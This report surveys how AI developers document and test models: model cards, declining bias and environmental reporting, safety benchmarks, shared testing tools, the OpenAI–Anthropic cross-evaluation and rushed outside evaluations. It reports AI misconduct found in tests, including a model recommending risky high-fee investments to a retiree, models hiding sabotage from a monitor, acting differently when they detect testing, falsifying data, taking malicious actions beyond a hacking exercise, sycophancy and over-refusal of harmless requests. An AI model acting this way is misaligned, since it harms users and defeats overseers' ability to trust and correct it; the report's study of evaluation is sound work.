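By October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used a program to search the cards for keywords and see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
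|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model cards had clearly spread faster than the reporting they were meant to contain. Fewer than one card in six had an evaluation section, and developers who reported results tended to give a single figure for the whole test, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end. The gap was widening, because the share of cards with a training section was rising while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

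Few cards had an environmental section, and software generated most of those sections. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained standard text from two tools that automatically build a model and part of its card. Developers are evidently more likely to report a figure when it takes no effort to produce.

Detailed model cards can also increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Because the experiment tested whole cards, it cannot show whether including information about a model's biases increases downloads.

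Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had model cards, 376 of which had fields on safety. Many of these fields contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content and didn't describe any test. How much developers wrote about safety and governance depended on the company and had almost nothing to do with a model's popularity, so user demand does not seem to be driving disclosure.

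### Seven kinds of social effect

Reuel and colleagues made the most thorough study of what developers report about their models' effects on society. They collected the documents that developers published with 186 model releases, and another 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly studies and rankings by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
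- unequal performance, for example between languages or groups of people
- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Each subject received a score from 0 to 3. A developer that wrote nothing about bias, for example, got 0, and one that only warned that its model could be biased got 1. Giving a result on a named test earned 2. For a 3, the developer also had to explain the method and its limits well enough for a reader to understand the result. The scale was slightly easier for the two kinds of cost, where listing the hardware could earn 1. It measured detail and not quality, so a poor test could score 3 if the developer described it fully.

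Most release documents left out most of the subjects. Half had nothing on sensitive content, 67% had nothing on bias, and 92% had nothing on labour. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

That comparison makes developers' reports look less detailed than they were. The researchers scored every release on all seven subjects, giving a zero for each omission, but scored outside studies only on the subjects they covered. By the study's figures, the 61 releases that addressed bias averaged about 2.2 on that subject. Developers who reported on bias therefore usually gave real results, but two thirds of releases didn't address it.

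Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but estimating its carbon emissions requires information about the computers used to train it. None of the outside sources covered labour, since only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

### What fell and what did not

The yearly averages below combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores for release documents, weighted by the number of models.

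| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting collapsed, and bias reporting fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. Reporting on sensitive content declined less, and reporting on unequal performance shows no clear trend. The scores for bias reporting are also erratic, and reached 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

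An average like this can fall without any company changing its behaviour if developers who never reported much release a growing share of the models. Chinese developers, for instance, averaged 0.25 on bias, against 1.09 for American ones. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic, so at least some large developers did start reporting less.

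### Why developers report less

A developer may report less about bias because it has stopped running the tests, keeps the results private, or has moved its effort to severe risks such as weapons and hacking. The reason matters because a rule requiring companies to publish their results would do little if they weren't running the tests.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build models or evaluations, only five of them at for-profit companies. They found the interviewees through professional contacts and showed them charts of the decline before asking them to explain it. Some interviewees may have been explaining a trend they hadn't noticed, at companies where they had never worked.

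The interviews best support the explanation that companies withhold information, at least about environmental impact. An evaluation developer at a for-profit company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Some environmental information on Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out, but half a year to a year and a half after release. A model designer at an American company said that bias received reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Playing it down could mean less testing, less publicity or both.

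Some evidence also suggests that companies don't run the tests. The same designer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are legally required. Others said that bias depends too much on context for existing tests to capture, or that their organisation lacked the staff. These reasons could explain why a company never ran a test, but not why it would drop one. None of the published quotations describes a company abandoning a test. Interviews at older technology companies even found that fairness testing became more organised after 2023, although mostly for other kinds of AI.

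The published interviews contain no direct evidence of a shift towards severe risks. The researchers asked about social effects and excluded outside evaluations of subjects like biological weapons, so they were unlikely to find such a shift even if it had happened. Interviewees said toxic content took priority because it can embarrass a company and frighten off business customers.

Other documents make the shift plausible. Abraham and Bucknall report that Meta's card for Llama 4 covers hacking, weapons and child safety, while Reuel and colleagues found that Meta's reporting on bias was getting vaguer. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 256 cards contained terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 183 contained terms related to bias. But a company can add one kind of test without cutting another, and only its budgets and test records would show whether staff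 had moved.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Some major models launched without a card. Google made the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published the model's card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

Both explanations make more sense for dangerous capabilities than for social effects. A model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to be the first that can help build a weapon, but it may be just as biased, and more people may use it if it is cheap. Similarly, the public could already use Google's experimental version, so any bias in it could affect them.

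Reuel and colleagues found that the reports developers published after releasing a model tended to be more thorough than earlier ones. However, fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took a year and a half to appear, by which time customers had already chosen a model and built products on it.

xAI has moved from publishing almost nothing to publishing something. It scored zero on all seven subjects for every model that Reuel and colleagues examined. Later, in its card for Grok 4.1, it reported tests of malicious use in several languages and corrected a mistake in its earlier reporting.

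Public reports are rarest in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found safety results for a named model in 31 cases, and the results were available by launch in only nine of them. With so many releases, the count must include many minor versions, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

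These companies may well have tested far more models than that, because Chinese rules require them to submit chatbot assessments to the authorities but not to publish them.

### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, including training data, computing power, tests and how people use the models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

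Much of the drop may come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, none of which scored above 32. Without these four, the average would have been 49.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare a report for the index, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for their information and may have missed some that the companies would have supplied.

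AI21 Labs, however, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but stopped in 2025. This is better evidence of a decline than the overall average, because the company and the type of information are the same in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports that the 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models.

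Companies were less secretive about safety testing than about many other areas. Most published risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. IBM received the top score, 95, although it had earned no points for red-teaming in the study of the White House pledges.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The e-commerce engineer in China described her employer's attitude to safety rules similarly.

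### Which version did the developer test?

Even a detailed card may not describe the model that customers are using. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that sell access to their models online and found that seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identified the fixed version it had tested, and only for some of its results. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the version described in the card.

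The first difficulty is that a company can replace a model but keep its name. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Mitchell and colleagues had put the version number near the top of their card, partly so that people could link known faults to the right version.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which of these produced the scores. An auditor who found twice as many harmful answers as OpenAI reported would not be able to tell whether OpenAI had tested a different version, changed the model afterwards or made a mistake in its test.

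Changes outside the model matter too. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions or adjust the filter that blocks harmful answers without changing the model's name. For example, Microsoft applies a content filter by default when it sells access to GPT-5, but OpenAI's own service does not.

Anthropic is a partial exception because, for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score from several internal versions of a model, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible, cautious way to estimate the worst the model could do, but the score does not describe the product on sale.

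One person scored all nine companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The findings concern what outsiders can verify, so they do not show that any company published results for the wrong model. The problem looks fixable. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the files produces a different code. Companies that keep their models secret may be reluctant to go that far, but they could at least print the dated version name beside each result.

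## Public benchmarks, shared test software and tests of rivals' models

Nobody else can repeat a developer's result without the test, even when the model card names the exact version tested. A test can reach another organisation as a fixed set of questions, as software that others can run and alter, or through an agreement between two developers to test each other's models. Fixed questions are the easiest to copy, but companies seem to make little use of many published safety questions.

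### Benchmarks whose makers hear nothing back

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It has several of the attributes that Rogers linked to fast adoption, since it is easy to try and produces a number everyone can see. Yet people who build safety benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five such people between November 2025 and January 2026, four in industry and one at a university. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it.

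The interviewees in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for safety decisions at their own companies. They described internal tests that drew on red-teaming, records of how people used the product, and user complaints. Staff revised these tests constantly. One interviewee thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, since a bad score has no particular consequences for a model. Another worried that a good score could make developers feel safer than they should.

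Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The man who had heard nothing back had meant to maintain his, but saw little reason to keep working on something that perhaps nobody used. The fifth estimates an "expiration date" for each set of questions he publishes and regularly writes new ones.

Safety benchmarks are also hard to agree on. When the university researcher was building one about mental health, he found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which replies were harmful. He held training sessions and group discussions, and had the experts label the replies several times. Another interviewee thought a benchmark should record such disagreements instead of trying to remove them, since people in different countries may recognise different stereotypes. In an internal test, a company can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring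 replies against its own policy.

Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media cannot represent the field, and none of them specialised in weapons or hacking. Public benchmarks have been more widely adopted in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological-risk tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% of those in OpenAI's and 80% of those in Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets of questions were publicly described, including a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit. These benchmarks probably spread partly because a question about virology is more likely to have an agreed answer than one about harm to a distressed user, and partly because few AI developers employ enough virologists to write a good test themselves.

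### What people do with a score

People who use benchmarks mostly trust them for comparisons. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All 19 used scores to tell whether one model was better than another, but the product and policy staff rarely thought a score could establish that a model was good enough to release.

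Bad scores mattered more than good ones. One interviewee recalled colleagues working late to swap in another version of a model after its scores came in worse than expected shortly before release. Another said that a very poor result could end a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. These accounts may differ because they come from different workplaces. They also fit a pattern in which a low score usually leads to fixes and only occasionally to cancellation.

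In academic research, a higher score was often enough by itself. One interviewee said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark would not get published. Universities therefore have reasons to produce and use benchmarks, and companies may not share those reasons.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are easy to use, widely accepted and well supported by software. But they also conclude that product and policy staff doubt the benchmarks provide enough useful information. In Rogers's terms, these benchmarks lack relative advantage over a company's own tests. One interviewee who developed safety tests couldn't use public ones because his company had its own definition of safety. Another, who worked on medical AI, found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic.

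### How a test wears out

Once every good model passes a benchmark, researchers call it saturated, and it loses much of its use. Suppose a test contains 200 harmful requests, and one model responds properly to 198 of them and another to 199. That difference could easily be chance, so the test no longer helps anyone choose between the models or measure further progress.

Leaked questions cause a different problem by raising a model's score without making it safer to use. Suppose a model would respond properly to 60% of questions it had never seen, but half of the 200 questions were in its training data and it has learned the expected responses. It will get those 100 right and about 60 of the others, scoring about 80%. The interviewee who sets expiration dates considered a question fully valid only until he had shared it with anyone.

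Saturation has a different meaning in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score suggests greater risk. Once models pass, as Anthropic's did on most of its quick biology tests, the developer needs harder tests to find out how high the risk is.

Anthropic has also added harder tests of its safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, introduced "higher-difficulty" versions of its single-request tests. Anthropic labelled these experimental and reported them alongside the older ones, with separate sets of harmful and harmless requests. It also tested the model in longer conversations. Keeping the older tests allows comparisons with earlier models, but they may add little to a release decision if nearly every new model passes them. xAI, by contrast, stopped using its honesty test, MASK, as a release condition and did not say whether the test had stopped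 being informative.

Another difficulty is that models with web access may find a way to bypass a question during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, after better checks found 14 more cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. Two scores fell by only 0.24 percentage points each. BrowseComp measures ability, not safety, but a safety benchmark with its answers online could have the same problem.

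A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, explains that a simulated workplace which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice. As Hardy and colleagues' interviewees had found with other benchmarks, the test was useful for ranking models but less reliable for estimating how often they would misbehave.

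OpenAI also develops new tests by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to look for new ways a model might misbehave, such as using someone else's password to finish a task. When the agents find a failure that existing tests miss, staff check it and turn it into a new fixed test. OpenAI can also replay real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how different models would continue them. University researchers seldom have access to such conversations, which makes it harder for them to keep a public benchmark up to date.

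### Anthropic's case against counting refusals

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request at a time and count how often it refuses. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* argued that developers need to check whether the model did the right thing, which is sometimes not to refuse. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends also measuring how often models refuse harmless requests, as China's compulsory chatbot tests already do.

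Tests that use single requests also miss dangers that emerge gradually. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a person asking a series of questions about a romance scam. Each question might seem innocent, but together they reveal a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives any inappropriate reply.

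This rule can make the same model look much worse. If a model gives a bad reply 2% of the time, and each reply is independent of the others, it would pass 98% of single-request tests but only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of ten-reply conversations. In a real conversation the replies affect one another, so the figure could be higher or lower. A developer that switches to testing whole conversations may therefore report a lower score than a rival whose model is no safer.

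Scoring these conversations is also difficult. Developers often use an AI model as the judge because people can't read thousands of transcripts. Anthropic warns that such a judge may miss harmful information, or favour longer replies or its own developer's models. It might pass a dangerous answer because the answer includes a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test.

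Some tests are also risky to run. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. It added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. A company that copies such a test may have to copy the containment and monitoring too, which takes more work than downloading a list of questions.

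The recommendations are sensible, though they come from a developer that already has the staff and computing power to follow them. Anthropic is also funding outside work through a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies the programme, likewise asks researchers to count unnecessary refusals as failures. The grants could help spread Anthropic's methods, because researchers who want the money have a reason to follow its advice.

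### Software that others can alter

Shared test software saves other organisations from building their own tools to run test questions on a model and score its replies. Microsoft's PyRIT provided such tools for red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a more general program called Inspect. The user supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the tasks on a chosen model and saves the prompts, replies, settings and scores.

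The hacking test with forty practice networks would suit Inspect well. The company that wrote the test could share the tasks and the program that checks whether the model returned the right file, and a rival could run them on its own model. But if the rival gave its model more attempts, the two companies' scores would not be comparable.

That setting can change scores substantially. According to the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

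Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, tests models in generated conversations instead of with a fixed list of questions. The tester writes a short description of a situation. An AI model called the auditor acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing documents and the results of computer commands. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or helping with a crime.

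*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used an earlier in-house tool of this kind in 2025. In one test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would protect its existing goals, the auditor was told to play a partner at a wealth-management firm whose AI adviser would soon be ordered to favour risky investments. The auditor didn't carry out the scenario quite as planned, but GPT-4.1 readily recommended risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old retired client who worried about volatility. A fixed question about goals would probably have missed this failure.

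This flexibility makes the scores harder to interpret, because the judge's average depends on which situations people choose to test. Anthropic called its own set of 250 "fairly arbitrary". Bowman and colleagues therefore regard the absolute scores as meaningless, though clear differences between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour.

### Who uses the shared tools

Outsiders have adapted Anthropic's tools to other subjects. A researcher in the MATS training programme divided Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, into 205 testable rules and used Petri to create conversations of up to 30 turns about each one. *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety*, by amaljithkuttamath, uses the structure of Bloom, an automated behaviour-testing tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. Anthropic had published Bloom results for four behaviours,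 including sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and sabotage, while the new tests covered medical questions, such as whether Claude would repeat invented health warnings. Software makes this kind of adaptation easier because users can replace the scenarios and keep the rest.

Inspect is evidently common enough that other projects support its records. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results, partly through a public database that can convert records from Inspect and two other testing programs. This is evidence that people outside the institute use Inspect, but it doesn't show how many developers do, or whether they use it before releasing a model.

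The institute also works directly with Anthropic. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of models helping with safety research inside an AI company. The institute shared early results in November 2025 and has since expanded the tests. Both organisations can learn from the collaboration, whatever software they use. It is weaker evidence that the industry has adopted the tools, because developers that neither built them nor helped with the tests would need to use them too.

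Shared software hasn't yet made published results easy to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Software can record these settings automatically, but developers still have to publish them.

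### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They shared the results with each other before publishing them in August, to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. This also gave each company a chance to object to unflattering findings, but both still published some, about their own models or their rival's.

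Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns with each model. Claude judged the conversations, usually with the model's identity hidden, and staff reviewed some of the transcripts. Anthropic also ran hand-built tests, including fictional situations in which a model could resort to blackmail.

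Bowman and colleagues found no severely misaligned model, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic had expected to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most measures. However, it scored high for refusing harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

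The comparison was not entirely fair to OpenAI. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. Claude models were much better at hiding sabotage from a monitor, but mostly because they used tools more successfully in this setup. A company that borrows another's test could easily report that a rival's model is safer when it is only worse at using the software.

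OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, invented facts, or schemed. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Claude was more cautious about giving uncertain answers, while OpenAI's models answered more readily but somewhat less accurately. The scheming test used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The highest and lowest rates of scheming both came from models designed to reason at length.

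How much either company changed because of the exercise is unclear. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after the tests but before the reports were published, had improved on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse. Anthropic reported progress on misuse and sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and had changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. But both models appeared so soon after the tests that much of the work on them must have been finished by then. The effect on Anthropic's evaluations is clearer, because the company said that working with OpenAI's models had shown it many ways to improve them.

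### Why the exchange did not become routine

Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing. They took a lot of organising, and each company had to learn to use unfamiliar models. Publishing the test materials would let more developers and outside evaluators use them without separate agreements. The Frontier Model Forum offers another way to share methods, including through its *Issue Brief* on good practice in safety evaluations.

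*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (The Information, September 2026) reported that the two companies later came close to a second exchange. Under the proposed contract, each would have had access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Rai described the talks as continuing, but two days later Ehsan wrote that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). The Information placed the idea in "the recent past", which fits Ehsan's account better.

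In Rogers's terms, the 2025 exercise was a successful trial that never became routine. Each exchange needs two competitors to agree, and either can withdraw, whereas a benchmark can spread without its author's involvement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for METR, an outside evaluator that, unlike OpenAI, does not sell a competing model.

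## Outside evaluators before release

In a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 98% of leading experts backed outside audits and external red teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all since let outsiders test models before release, but the testers may get only a few days. Experts can agree that a company should commission an audit without agreeing on how long the auditor needs, what it may see or who should pay, and developers have mostly decided these things themselves.

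### Who tests the models

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, and many of them specialise. METR, which ran the 2023 trials of GPT-4 and Claude, studies whether models can act on their own and automate AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio tests whether models have abilities that could help someone misuse biology, and the security company Irregular tests their hacking abilities.

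Governments test models too. The US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart that November. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that it then chose Scale AI as the first private company to assess models on its behalf. Scale AI mainly provides training data for AI, so it might test its own customers' models. Both institutes belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption".

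OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what such testers can add. The UK AI Security Institute designed a test around recent incidents, giving Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as inventing identities to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI included these unflattering results in the system card.

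Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four unnamed red-teaming organisations looked for ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attack.

The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers in late 2025 for its AI Safety Index. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

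| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Version tested | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | Early snapshots | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and the UK and US institutes | Two to three weeks | Included one without filters or training to refuse | Testers, but pre-release work needs company approval |
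| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Included one without filters or training to refuse | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT, a state-backed Chinese institute | Not given | Included one without filters or training to refuse | Testers, without approval once the model is out |
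| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | | | |

Outside testing had clearly spread, though three of the eight developers reported none. The table is a poor guide to the quality of that testing. xAI allowed the longest access, but it didn't name its testers, so nobody can judge their competence. Z.ai had the most generous publication terms, but the state-backed institute that tested its model may have its own reasons for keeping results private. OpenAI named the most testers, but they finished after its staff were already using the model widely.

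### Four days with Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release in September 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then received only four business days (six calendar days), according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. According to AEF-1, a standard cited in the disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. SecureBio helped to write the standard and has adopted it, as have several other evaluators. SecureBio's account of how it follows AEF-1 covers five subjects:

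- Access: it asks for a version close to the one on sale and another without safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
- Conflicts of interest: it discloses any funding from the developer, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- Autonomy: it chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its own report.
- Methods and results: it discloses which tests it ran, with which settings, and how long it had.
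- Sensitive information: it withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, but a developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

The standard binds the evaluators who adopt it but gives them no power over developers. SecureBio could follow AEF-1 and still receive a fifth of the time often necessary under the standard. But readers know SecureBio had four days because it followed the standard's disclosure rule. OpenAI's system card describes SecureBio's results at length without mentioning how long it had.

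Shortening an evaluation can cut testing time disproportionately, because setup takes the same time either way. If an evaluator needs two days to connect its tools and check that they work with a new model, a four-day window leaves two days for testing. A 20-day window is five times as long but leaves 18 days, or nine times as much testing time.

Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. A version of Astra without safety training gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, although SecureBio's experts questioned how practical the method was. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

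Short testing periods mainly weaken findings that a model can't do something or doesn't misbehave, because the testers may have stopped too early. They have less effect on a finding that a model can do something dangerous, since one success is enough to show it. Apollo Research, which had three days with OpenAI's Astra, made this point about its own results. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

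Astra was not an isolated case. SecureBio (2026) had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which included six weekdays. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

OpenAI had paused work on Astra in August to tighten security, so it was not rushing everything about the model. Shortly before the launch, it described its preparations and the remaining risks. Outside testers may get so little time partly because they come last, when the model is nearly finished and the company has a launch date in mind. Fairness teams and Chinese red-teamers described the same problem inside their own companies.

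### From six months to a few days

Testers had complained about this more than a year earlier. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test its most powerful models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, through automated tools and tests of near-final models.

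Both parts of the reply are partly right, since a program can run tests overnight that would take people weeks, and a near-final model is close to what customers will get. But automation helps mostly with tests that already exist. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes specialists in virology and molecular biology questioning a model by hand, which a faster program would not speed up much. Waiting for a near-final model also delays testing.

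The later figures don't show a clear trend. The two to three weeks for GPT-5 was the longest any tester had, while the figures for GPT-5.5 and Astra cover only SecureBio. All are far shorter than six months. Developers now release models much more often, and a small update to a well-tested model may not need months of study. That reasoning doesn't apply to Astra, which OpenAI described as a significant step up in hacking ability.

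### Why testing can spread and stay weak

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that rejects a four-day window may get no access, and the developer can release the model anyway. If the evaluator accepts, it learns something useful, and the developer can list another outside test in its system card. Both sides therefore have a reason to go ahead, and the practice spreads without the terms improving.

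Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, usually under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time. For example, SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol thanks OpenAI's staff "for the opportunity" to do the testing, which is ordinary politeness but not something an inspector would usually say to the business being inspected.

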